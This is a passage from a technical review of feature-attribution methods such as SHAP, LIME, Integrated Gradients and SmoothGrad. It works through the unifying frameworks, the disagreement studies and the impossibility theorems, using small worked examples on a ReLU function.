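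They also proved that neither explanation can change abruptly between nearby inputs if the slope of f has an upper limit. The plain gradient has no such guarantee. On the small function, it jumps from (0, 0) to (1, 1) as x1 + x2 passes 1, while SmoothGrad rises gradually.

### How the neighbourhood sets the answer

At (2, 1) the sum inside the ReLU is 2, so the slope in each direction is 1. With unit noise on both inputs, the sum has mean 2 and variance 2, and is positive about 92% of the time. The slope is 1 in those cases and 0 in the rest, so averaging the slopes gives scores of (0.92, 0.92). Doubling the noise's standard deviation lowers both scores to 0.76, and they approach 0.5 as the noise grows.

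Scaling both inputs towards zero by the same random factor gives the Integrated Gradients scores, (4/3, 2/3). If each input has its own random factor, the altered inputs fill a rectangle instead of a line. The sum is then positive three quarters of the time, and multiplying this fraction by the inputs gives (3/2, 3/4). These scores add up to 9/4 instead of 2, so even a small change to the neighbourhood can break the completeness of Integrated Gradients.

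All these figures are correct descriptions of the same function. They average its slope over different places.

### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues turn this into what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any model in G can achieve over all possible inputs. Then every explanation g*, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, has a worst error of at least d in some other neighbourhood.

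The proof takes the input at which g* errs most and uses the straight line from x to that input as the new neighbourhood. The worst error of g* on this line is its worst error anywhere, which is at least d because no model in G has a worst error below d.

For x1 between 0 and 2 and x2 between 0 and 1, the best linear model of the small function is (2/3)(x1 + x2) − 1/3. Its largest absolute error is 1/3, so d = 1/3. The gradient at (2, 1) corresponds to the model x1 + x2 − 1, which is exact near (2, 1) but predicts −1 instead of 0 at (0, 0).

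Han and colleagues conclude that there is no point looking for the best explanation until someone specifies a neighbourhood. This seems right, though the theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It shows only that one fixed linear model must fail somewhere on a nonlinear function, possibly at an input nobody will ever enter. It also doesn't help in deciding which neighbourhood matters.

The missing information may matter more to the person who receives an explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that local explanations reveal nothing tangible about a complex model unless its developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. Someone who knows only that the gradient at (2, 1) is (1, 1) can't tell whether the slope changes at a distance of 0.001 or never.

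### Recovering a linear model

If users can choose any neighbourhood, they need a reason to prefer one method to another. Han and colleagues propose a test they call model recovery. If f belongs to G, a method should return f exactly for some setting of its noise.

On continuous data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. The other five output each weight multiplied by its input. In Ancona and colleagues' investment example, the methods that pass give the return on each dollar, (1.05, 10), and the others give each investment's share of the final capital, (105,000, 10,000).

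Han and colleagues trace the failure to the loss, where the five methods implicitly give g the alteration ξ as its input but give f the altered input. Giving both models the same input would fix this. Integrated Gradients would then no longer multiply by the input and would return (2/3, 2/3) on the small function, and Gradient × Input would become the plain gradient.

For continuous data, they recommend the methods that pass or these repaired versions. For binary data, such as the presence or absence of a word, they recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion. They find none of the eight suitable for discrete data with more than two values, and suggest designing a new method by choosing G, Z, the loss and the way of combining x with ξ. Changing these choices can also modify an existing method. For instance, adding a penalty on the number of non-zero weights to SmoothGrad's loss would give a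 sparse version.

They also warn that switching features on and off can miss what a continuous function does in between. The function sin(πx) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so a method that tests the function only at those two values finds no effect.

However, model recovery favours local attributions because it defines a correct explanation as the model's weights. The score of $105,000 fails, even though it is right for someone who wants what Ancona and colleagues call a global attribution. Model recovery is a good test of whether a method answers the local question, but it can't show that this is the right question to ask.

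### Experiments on life expectancy and credit

Han and colleagues checked their results on two datasets. The World Health Organization (WHO) dataset has 2,938 rows and 20 features describing countries' health and economies, and the task is to predict life expectancy. The HELOC dataset has 9,871 rows and 24 features describing applications for home-equity credit, and the task is to predict whether an applicant made payments without falling 90 days behind. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks, with three, five and eight hidden layers. In each experiment, they explained predictions for 100 randomly chosen test points.

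In the first experiment, they ran seven of the methods (all but C-LIME) in a standard software library, then recomputed the explanations by fitting g with each method's matching neighbourhood and loss. The two versions were very close for every method. SmoothGrad approached the gradient as its noise shrank, and Integrated Gradients approached Gradient × Input as its line shortened. The theorems already imply most of this, but the experiment confirms that about 1,000 altered inputs are enough in practice.

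The model-recovery experiment on the WHO data used the linear regression, whose true weights are known. SmoothGrad and the gradient returned the weights, and the other five methods returned the weights times the inputs. The logistic regression on the HELOC data gave similar results.

In the last experiment, Han and colleagues tested the explanations by changing the features that each method ranked highest or lowest and measuring how far the prediction moved. They either set those features to zero or added Gaussian noise to them. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best with zeroed features, while SmoothGrad and the gradient did best with added noise.

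Han and colleagues point out that the choice of alterations in an evaluation largely determines which attribution method scores best. In the linear model, setting the first investment to zero removes $105,000 from the total and setting the second to zero removes $10,000, so this test favours scores that include the input. Adding a random dollar or two to each investment changes the total more through the second, so that test favours the weights.

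### Whether the loss was chosen to fit

A sceptic could say that any list of scores minimises some loss, so a framework with a free choice of loss can describe every method. The validity condition is meant to prevent this, but several of the eight methods satisfy it only loosely.

Occlusion is the clearest case. The summary table in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* pairs it with ordinary squared error on inputs that keep a single feature. On the small function, those inputs are (2, 0) and (0, 1), with outputs of 1 and 0, so the best fit is (1, 0). This gives the effect of each feature alone, whereas occlusion gives (2, 1). The proof in the appendix gets (2, 1) by fitting g to the drop in output when a feature is removed. That fit is perfect, but g doesn't match f at either input.

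LIME and Kernel SHAP have a related problem. Han and colleagues write that a g with binary inputs isn't a true approximation of an f with continuous inputs, yet their proofs for both methods use this pairing. The objection doesn't apply when the data are binary and every feature is present, because the alteration and the altered input are then the same list of zeros and ones.

Gradient matching also proves less than it seems to, because the average of any set of vectors minimises the mean squared distance to them. SmoothGrad averages gradients, so it must be the best fit under a loss that measures squared distance to those gradients.

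The match between SmoothGrad and C-LIME is much more informative. SmoothGrad uses only gradients and C-LIME uses only outputs, and neither method's loss was adjusted to produce the other's scores. A user who can't compute gradients, because a company provides only a model's outputs, can estimate SmoothGrad by regression. No comparable result links occlusion to the gradient on a nonlinear function.

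Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the framework, point out that writing the methods as fits also lets theorists prove a result once for the whole group. They describe the same kind of fit outside feature attribution, in a method called Datamodels. It trains a network on many subsets of its training data, then fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which examples were included. The linear model's weights are scores for training examples instead of pixels.

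### Methods that do not fit

The framework is restrictive enough to exclude some well-known methods. DeepLIFT and LRP don't qualify because they can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function but are wired differently. An approximation fitted using only the outputs and slopes of f must give both networks the same scores.

Han and colleagues exclude guided backpropagation from their framework because, according to earlier theory, the pictures it produces are largely independent of the model. This method passes only positive signals back through each ReLU. They also exclude Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a late convolutional layer by their gradients, on the similar grounds that it uses gradients of the scores before the softmax. This reason is less convincing, because the framework includes Simonyan and colleagues' gradient, which also starts from such a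 score.

Methods that discard the sign of the gradient don't fit the framework either, because weights that are never negative can't reproduce a model that has a negative slope. The framework therefore covers the plain gradient but not the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues, which discard its sign.

The frameworks of Lundberg and Lee and of Ancona and colleagues both include DeepLIFT. Lundberg and Lee's additive form accepts any list of scores, and Ancona and colleagues' chain rule follows the paths through a particular network, so it depends on the wiring. Han and colleagues explain the function that the network computes, whatever its wiring, so their framework excludes DeepLIFT. Oddly, it still counts Gradient × Input as a local approximation, even though DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives exactly the same scores in a ReLU network without biases.

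### How often methods disagree, and how people choose

Han and colleagues hoped that their framework would help practitioners who get conflicting explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies about such conflicts. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all thought it pointless to compare the scores themselves, since different methods use different scales. They considered two methods to disagree when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs.

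Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures and applied them to six of the eight methods (all but C-LIME and occlusion). Their data covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the records of 4,937 defendants, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some predictions. On news text, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same positions. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, whereas Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

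They then showed 25 people pairs of explanations, selected because they disagreed strongly, and asked which one each person would rely on. When people saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and Gradient × Input in 7.0%. A third of the reasons people gave were about a method's theory or publication date, about a third were that an explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

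Fourteen of the participants had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. The samples are small, but they give little reason to think that people choose a method by the neighbourhood in which it approximates the model.

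### Testing the explanation of disagreement

According to Han and colleagues, methods disagree because they approximate the model over different neighbourhoods with different losses. Krishna and colleagues' results roughly fit this explanation. Across their tabular models, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. These results are not an independent test of the framework, because Krishna and colleagues released their study a few months before it and two people worked on both.

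The pattern also suggests that the neighbourhood was not the main cause of the disagreement. The gradient and Gradient × Input use the same neighbourhood, the input itself, yet they disagreed strongly. Integrated Gradients uses the whole line from zero to the input but still agreed with Gradient × Input. The two groups differ in whether they multiply by the input, a difference the framework places in the loss. The split would therefore appear even for a linear model, where the neighbourhood has no effect.

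A more direct test would keep the method fixed and vary only how the inputs are altered. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, did something close to this with a network that detects floods in satellite radar images. Their method, a form of occlusion, alters one patch at a time and measures the average change in predicted probability over a chosen area, such as the predicted water. They varied the size and shape of the patches and tried five kinds of replacement, including the lowest value in each channel, the average of the background class and a shuffled version of the patch's own pixels.

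The resulting maps were sometimes ambiguous and sometimes contradicted each other, although the network and the method were the same. Changing the neighbourhood is therefore enough to make the maps disagree. The evidence is indirect, because Schlegel and Hänsch did not set out to test the framework, and changing the patches also changes what counts as a feature. But their case shows why no standard replacement is safe. A grey square may be a tolerable substitute for missing content in a photograph, but a pixel's value in a radar image can have a physical meaning, so the replacement may itself look like evidence.

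Sarpong and Commey treat the distribution of altered inputs as only one of five choices behind an attribution. The others are the value function, the reference input, the path from reference to input, and the rule for passing scores back through a network. They think it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct until someone has stated these choices. Herbinger and colleagues explain disagreement more narrowly, by how methods treat joint effects and dependence between features.

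## Splitting joint effects: a common account of why attributions differ

The methods in the earlier sections give several different attributions for ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at the input (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0). Most of the differences come from the joint effect of x1 and x2.

### Single effects and joint effects

For two features, we can calculate the effects from the four outputs of the value function v:

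- effect of x1 alone = v(x1) − v(none) = 1 − 0 = 1
- effect of x2 alone = v(x2) − v(none) = 0 − 0 = 0
- joint effect = v(both) − v(x1) − v(x2) + v(none) = 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1

With more features, every subset S has an effect of its own:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), where the sum runs over all subsets T of S.

This equals v(S) minus v(none) and the effects of all smaller subsets. Mathematicians call m the Möbius transform of v, and game theorists call m(S) the Harsanyi dividend of S. For every S, the effects of S and its subsets add up to v(S), and no other list of effects has this property.

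A joint effect can be negative. In Lundberg and Lee's fever and cough example, it is 2 − 5 − 5 = −8. Adding half of it to each symptom's own effect of 5 gives the Shapley value of 1, and adding all of it gives the occlusion value of −3.

On the small function, every method in the table below gives x1 its own effect of 1 and x2 its own effect of 0. The scores differ only because the methods split the joint effect differently.

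| Method | Joint effect given to x1 | Joint effect given to x2 | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single effects only | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | (3/2, 1/2) | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | (4/3, 2/3) | 2 |
| LIME, with the weights used earlier | 2/3 | 2/3 | (5/3, 2/3) | 7/3 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 3 |

With more features, the Shapley value divides each m(S) equally among the features in S. Occlusion gives each of those features all of m(S), so it counts a joint effect of five features five times.

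### How Integrated Gradients divides a joint effect

The four outputs are enough to calculate every row of the table except the one for Integrated Gradients, which also depends on what the function does between the baseline and the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, handle this by doing the same subtraction at every input, which turns each effect into a function. They call these synergy functions. For the small function they are

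- x1 alone: ReLU(x1 − 1)
- x2 alone: ReLU(x2 − 1)
- joint: ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2 − 1)

The joint function is zero whenever either input is at its baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that only this split satisfies four conditions, including completeness and a rule that no effect involves a feature the model ignores. The proof doesn't require a smooth function, so it applies to ReLU networks.

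Integrated Gradients attributions add when functions are added, so we can apply the method to the joint function separately. Along the line (2α, α), the joint function starts to rise at α = 1/3. Until α = 1/2, both inputs increase it, and x1 receives 1/3 while x2 receives 1/6. After that, x1 is above 1 and would raise the output on its own, so its further growth counts towards its single effect. The joint function now rises only through x2, which receives another 1/2. In total, x1 gets 1/3 and x2 gets 2/3, so the larger input gets the smaller share.

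Gradient × Input gives the same scores as occlusion, (2, 1), but not by sharing the joint effect. At x1 = 2, the single-effect function ReLU(x1 − 1) has a slope of 1, so it contributes 2 × 1 = 2 to the score of x1, twice the function's actual value of 1. The joint function is flat in x1 at that point, so it contributes nothing to this score.

Integrated Gradients divides a product of powers among the inputs in proportion to their exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of x1¹⁰⁰ · x2 at (2, 2) with a zero baseline, where Shapley values split the output equally but Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of it to x1. They find the equal split intuitively wrong and the Integrated Gradients split much fairer. I'm not sure the intuition is so clear, since setting either input to zero removes the entire output.

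They also argue that, for analytic functions (a class of very smooth functions), the way a gradient-based method divides such products determines all its scores. The argument assumes that the method is linear, and that its scores for a function's Taylor approximations approach its scores for the function itself. A Taylor series writes a function as a sum of powers, with coefficients taken from its derivatives at one point, but it may converge only near that point. For the sigmoid, which is analytic, the series around 0 converges only within a distance of π, and further out even Integrated Gradients violates the second assumption. The result therefore covers fewer functions than the paper states.

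### Fourteen methods as weighted sums of Taylor terms

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) bases its whole framework on a Taylor expansion of the network around the baseline b. A term such as (x1 − b1)² belongs to the single effect of x1, and one such as (x1 − b1)²(x2 − b2) belongs to the joint effect of x1 and x2. Setting a feature to its baseline makes every term that contains it zero, so the terms that contain exactly the features in S add up to the Harsanyi dividend m(S).

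An attribution is then a weighted sum of single and joint effects, and the methods differ in their weights. In one of their examples, a classifier for study rooms computes 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture. When all three objects are present, occlusion gives the book 3 + 2 = 5, and the Shapley value gives it 3 + 2/3.

Deng and colleagues propose three criteria for a fair division. The scores should account for nearly all of the Taylor terms. No feature should receive a share of an effect it isn't involved in. The shares of each effect should add up to the whole effect.

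| Methods | Criterion they violate |
|---|---|
| Gradient × Input, ε-LRP, Grad-CAM | Accounting for nearly all terms |
| LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor Decomposition | No shares for uninvolved features |
| Occlusion of single features, Prediction Difference | Shares add up to the whole |
| Occlusion of patches | No shares for uninvolved features; shares add up to the whole |
| Shapley value, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, DeepLIFT (both rules), Deep SHAP | None |

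Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, and Prediction Difference averages occlusion over many replacement values. LRP-αβ passes positive and negative contributions back separately.

Some of these judgements depend on what the scores are for and what counts as a feature. Occlusion breaks the third criterion because it gives each feature the entire joint effect, but this matters only if the scores are meant to divide up the output. Occluding patches breaks the second criterion because every pixel gets the score of its whole patch, but this objection doesn't apply if we count each patch as a single feature.

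The fourteen methods also have less in common than the formula suggests. For Gradient × Input, the proof expands the network around the input instead of the baseline. For f(x) = x² at x = 1 with a zero baseline, Gradient × Input gives 2, but the first-order Taylor term around the baseline is 0. The theorems for DeepLIFT and the other backward methods cover one layer at a time. According to these theorems, DeepLIFT's original rule assigns the same shares as Integrated Gradients, but it split the joint effect in half on the rewired version of the small function.

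A Taylor expansion also needs derivatives of every order, and a ReLU has no derivative at its corner. The small function is flat around (0, 0), so all its Taylor terms there are zero, and the series gives an output of 0 at (2, 1) instead of 2. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion doesn't apply to ReLU networks and suggest softplus, the smoothed ReLU log(1 + e^z), as a guide to how they behave. With this softplus, the series around the baseline converges at (2, 1), but with one twice as sharp, and so closer to a ReLU, it diverges there. The Harsanyi dividends avoid this problem because they need only the function's outputs.

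To check their formulas, Deng and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores for seven methods on handwritten digits. With only first- and second-order terms, the errors were at most 0.16% for a quadratic model and 2.69% for a small sigmoid network. This is a mild test because the baseline was the image itself with random noise added, and a short expansion is most accurate near its starting point. In other experiments, methods that met all three criteria usually predicted the effect of removing square patches better, and were slightly better on average at locating the object in a photograph. Deng and colleagues add that meeting the criteria doesn't make a method ideal.

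### Pure, partial and full effects

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, obtain the same effects from functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), a statistical method that splits a function into a constant, functions of one feature, functions of two features and so on. At a given input, the part for S equals m(S).

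In their scheme, the user chooses how to remove features and how much joint effects count. *Pure* effects exclude joint effects, *partial* effects are Shapley values, and *full* effects include joint effects entirely, as occlusion does. For the small function, the three effects are (1, 0), (3/2, 1/2) and (2, 1) respectively. The scheme extends to groups of features, and to whole datasets if we replace the output with its variance or the model's accuracy. A permutation test, for example, measures a full effect on accuracy.

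The first choice affects the second, because a joint effect depends on both the value function and the model. With the baseline at (1, 0), the small function has single effects of 1 each and no joint effect, and every method in the first table gives (1, 1). Conditional removal can also create a joint effect when the model has none. For the model f = x1 with two coins that always match, it produces single effects of 1/2 each and a joint effect of −1/2, although the model never uses x2.

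Fumagalli and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated data. Their model is 2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, and a fourth feature has no effect. At (1, 1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, x1 has a pure effect of 2, a partial effect of about 2.83 and a full effect of 4. When they raised the correlation between features to 0.9 and used conditional removal, all four features had equally high pure effects, including the irrelevant one, because each feature's value nearly determines the others. The full effects were small for the same reason.

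They also explained how a language model rated the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect and a positive Shapley value. Its joint effects with "bad" and with "enjoyable" were strongly positive, which makes sense for a word that reverses a criticism. From the pure effects alone, a reader would conclude that "but" made the rating worse. In a model of California house prices, median income had almost no pure effect on the variance of the predictions but a strong full effect, mainly through joint effects with latitude and longitude.

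The framework doesn't fully cover LIME, whose weights depend on distance. It also only partly covers some gradient-based methods, because they divide a joint effect according to finer details than its total size, as Integrated Gradients does with its shares of 1/3 and 2/3.

### Regions where the methods agree

If joint effects cause the disagreement, one remedy is to explain the model separately in regions where those effects are small. GRANITE, the region-splitting method described earlier, does this and also reduces differences between removal rules. Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two methods in the scheme remove features in the same way, the difference between their scores for a feature is a weighted sum of the joint effects that include it, so the scores agree if all those effects are zero.

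Suppose a model contains the term 3·x1·x2, where x2 is −1 or 1 with equal probability and x1 averages zero. With marginal removal, the pure effect of x1 is 0 and its full effect is 3·x1·x2. After a split on x2, both effects are 3·x1 in the region where x2 is 1 and −3·x1 in the region where x2 is −1.

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on hourly bicycle rentals from 2011 and 2012, with ten features about time and weather. One split separated working days, when rentals peaked at rush hour, from other days, when they peaked in the afternoon. The table below shows how much disagreement remained after one, two and three levels of splitting, as a percentage of the original. The ranges cover three kinds of model.

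| What differs between the two methods | What they explain | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of joint effects | Single predictions | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Treatment of joint effects | Accuracy | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Marginal or conditional removal | Single predictions | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Marginal or conditional removal | Accuracy | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

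These reductions are large, and they were measured on test data that was not used to choose the regions. But GRANITE chooses its regions to minimise this disagreement, so the experiment shows that such regions exist for this dataset, not that they help people understand the model better. Three levels of splits can also produce eight separate explanations.

Herbinger and colleagues note that the method works best when effects change abruptly, and that smooth changes may require many regions. A sharp bend can also cause problems. The small function bends along the diagonal x1 + x2 = 1, but each split uses only one feature, so the splits can follow the diagonal only in steps.

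### GRALIS and its missing share

*GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) proposes a method that combines the Shapley value with Integrated Gradients. To score a feature, the method takes each possible set of other features and moves that set and the feature together along a straight line from the baseline to the input, while everything else stays at the baseline. It then averages the feature's Integrated Gradients scores over these lines, using the Shapley weights. A further weight, the kernel, favours sets whose values are close to the baseline.

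Without the kernel, the small function gives x1 a score of 1 when it moves alone and 4/3 when it moves with x2, for an average of 7/6. The scores for x2 are 0 and 2/3, for an average of 1/3. The total is 3/2, although the output is 2. Half of the joint effect is missing because each feature gets its share only when the other one also moves, and that case has a weight of 1/2. Fanale proves that, for functions built from products of distinct features, a joint effect of d features keeps only 1/d of its value.

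The kernel can introduce further problems. For x1·x2 at (2, 1), the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both give (1, 1). Fanale's formula with a kernel of width 1 gives about (0.38, 0.12), so the scores add up to only a quarter of the output, and two features with equal Shapley values get unequal scores. Fanale acknowledges this loss of symmetry and also withdraws the idea that GRALIS becomes Kernel SHAP or LIME at extreme kernel widths.

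According to the paper's unifying theorem, any linear and continuous attribution rule is a weighted sum, or integral, of contributions. This follows directly from the Riesz representation theorem, a standard result about linear functions. Fanale proves it for one feature at a time, after fixing which contributions each method uses. The unifying theorem therefore adds little to the assumption of linearity, and it doesn't show that the methods divide joint effects in the same way.

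The case for combining the two approaches rests on a benchmark by Gevaert and colleagues, in which methods based on sets of features and methods based on gradients did well on different tests. Fanale leaves open whether GRALIS has the strengths of both. The paper's test, which used a single network and 1,187 images of breast tissue, is preliminary, and a separate paper contains the fuller comparison with other methods. The bounds on sampling error may be useful to anyone who already wants GRALIS scores, but the theory gives no reason to prefer these scores to those from a method that divides the whole joint effect.

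### Who should get the joint effect

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use much the same algebra as Deng and colleagues, but the two groups lean towards different ways of dividing joint effects. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn favour gradient-based methods for continuous inputs because they distinguish between the features in a joint effect. Deng and colleagues suggest that the Shapley value may suit image classification better, since Integrated Gradients usually gives larger shares to brighter pixels.

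One could avoid the dispute by reporting joint effects separately. For the small function, the explanation would be 1 for x1, 0 for x2 and 1 for the pair. But n features have 2^n subsets, so in practice methods report effects only up to some group size and have to divide the larger effects among the groups they report. This raises the same choice between equal shares and shares by exponent. The Shapley–Taylor index, limited to pairs, divides the effect x1²·x2·x3 equally among the three pairs. Sum of Powers, a method that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose, gives 3/8 to each pair that includes x1 and 1/4 to the other.

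Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that one best method exists, because different sets of reasonable conditions single out different methods. The small function shows why. Once we have chosen the baseline, the network's outputs fix the size of the joint effect at 1, but they are equally compatible with shares of 1/2 and 1/2 or of 1/3 and 2/3. Integrated Gradients uses outputs between the baseline and the input that the Shapley value ignores, but nothing in the network determines whether those outputs should count. Since no fact about the model determines how to divide the joint effect, the reason for a particular division has to come from how someone wants to use the scores.

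## Theorems on the limits of attributions that share axioms

SHAP and Integrated Gradients divide joint effects differently, but both satisfy the axioms of completeness and linearity. Linearity means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a method can satisfy both axioms and still do no better than guessing at some common uses of attribution.

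### One score for opposite behaviours

The problem appears even with one feature. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, and we compare f(x) = x with a function g that rises as 4x up to x = 0.5 and then falls as 3 − 2x.

Both functions output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Since x is the only feature, every complete method gives it a score of 1 for both f and g. But if x rises from 1 to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.8.

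A score of zero can mislead in the same way. The function sin(πx) is 0 at both points, so x scores 0 even though the output is falling at x = 1.

### The task as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat interpreting an attribution as a hypothesis test. The reader sees the scores and has to choose between two claims about how the output behaves when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. In recourse, for example, an applicant who was refused a loan may want to know whether a slightly higher income would help. In a search for spurious features, a developer may want to know whether a watermark in a photograph affects the classifier at all.

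Suppose the two claims are that the output rises as the feature increases and that the output falls as the feature increases. *Sensitivity* is the lowest probability, over all models whose output rises, that the reader answers "rises". *Specificity* is the lowest probability, over all models whose output falls, that the reader answers "falls". A perfect test scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "rises" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which always sum to 1.

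Theorem 3.3 states that for any complete and linear method, and any rule for turning its scores into an answer,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the class of models must be rich enough that, for any model in it, there are others that behave the same way near the input but follow different linear pieces further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Second, the question must concern only the neighbourhood of the input, and the baseline, or at least part of a baseline distribution, must lie outside that neighbourhood.

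We can follow the proof with the same baseline and input, and δ = 0.2.

1. Choose any score c and any slope s. Between 0.8 and 1.2, let the function be c + s(x − 1).
2. Draw a straight line from 0 at the baseline to c − 0.2s at x = 0.8, where the neighbourhood begins.
3. The function now goes from 0 at the baseline to c at the input, so its score is c whatever the slope s is. For c = 1, a slope of 1 gives f, and a slope of −2 gives a function that climbs to 1.4 and then falls to 1, much like g.
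4. For several features, build one such function for each and add them up. Linearity allows us to score the functions separately, so we can match any list of scores while choosing each slope freely.
5. Every list of scores therefore belongs to some model that rises and some model that falls. If the reader answers "rises" with probability p on seeing those scores, the sensitivity is at most p and the specificity at most 1 − p.

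Step 4 also requires that a feature get no credit for a function that doesn't depend on it. Conditional SHAP can break this rule when features are correlated. Bilodeau and colleagues prove their result only for marginal SHAP and leave the conditional version to future work.

The theorem is more specific than Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem, which shows only that an explanation must fail in some neighbourhood. Here, the scores don't answer the question even when the reader chooses the neighbourhood in advance.

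### Random functions and trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate that, for models drawn at random, a score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time on average.

A function with two straight pieces of equal length shows where the quarter comes from. Suppose the slopes are drawn independently from the same distribution, and each piece is equally likely to rise or fall. The score is the total change over both pieces, but only the second piece determines the behaviour at the input. The pieces go in opposite directions half of the time, and in half of those cases the first is steeper, which gives the score the wrong sign. Adding pieces makes the score less reliable because the last piece contributes a smaller share of the total. If the slopes are normally distributed, the sign is wrong a third of the time with four pieces and about 40% of the time with ten.

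Training doesn't draw networks at random in this way, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They used ten networks for each dataset and 20 test examples. They turned each score into an answer by comparing it with a threshold, and tried 40 thresholds in case zero was the wrong one. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often came close to random guessing. They also tested the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover because they are not complete.

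The gradient has an advantage when the change in input is small. At x = 1 it correctly gives 1 for f and −2 for g. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can succeed at local questions on which SHAP and Integrated Gradients fail. It can still mislead about larger changes. At x = 0.45 the slope of g is 4, but raising x by 0.2 moves it past the peak and lowers the output from 1.8 to 1.7.

Often the reader does not need an attribution. Running f at 0.9 and 1.1 gives 0.9 and 1.1, while running g at the same points gives 1.2 and 0.8. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once the task is defined, repeated evaluations like these can outperform many methods that are more complicated. If an effect appears in a tenth of the neighbourhood, 30 random trials will miss it only about 4% of the time. This approach needs access to the model, and it takes a lot of computation if the question involves many features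 changing together.

### Whether real models escape the theorem

Even a model as simple as g, which has only two straight pieces, causes trouble. The average-case result and the experiments do not depend on finding the worst model. These facts weaken the objection that a method can fail in the worst case and still work nearly always.

A better objection is that training doesn't produce arbitrary functions, and the score can be informative if we know something about the function. Suppose the slope can change by at most β for each unit that x moves. A score of 1 over a distance of 1 then means that the slope at the input is at least 1 − β/2, so if β is below 2, the output must be rising there. The function g violates every such limit because its slope jumps from 4 to −2 at the corner, and so does any function with a ReLU's corner in it.

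Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (also listed as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*), examine how much a reader has to know for an explanation to be informative. They start with the set of all functions the reader considers possible that give the observed prediction. An explanation is informative if it reduces the complexity of this set, measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

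| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The slope is limited and can't change too fast |
| Marginal SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited, given enough data points |

The result for SHAP is more surprising than the one for the gradient, since SHAP averages over much of the input space while the gradient uses a single point. It holds because SHAP scores at an input depend only on the overall average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with it. A deep tree can fit any finite set of other points using leaves so small that they contain none of those inputs. Günther and colleagues prove the same for models that add up one deep tree per feature. For such a model, SHAP reports each tree's contribution exactly, but only at the value the feature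 takes in the input being explained.

The objection about training therefore succeeds only when someone can show that the model is simple. Trained networks may well be simpler than the models the theorems allow for, but the reader of an attribution usually has no measurement of how much simpler, and SHAP's results on trained networks give little reason for confidence.

SHAP's defenders have a stronger argument when they say that it measures something different. A score of 1 for g correctly records that moving x from 0 to 1 took the output from 0 to 1. The theorem doesn't contradict this, but it does rule out inferring the effect of a small change from the size of a contribution. A similar inference failed for the patient with a fever and a cough. Anyone who accepts this defence can't use single SHAP explanations for recourse or for finding spurious features unless they have other evidence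 about the model.

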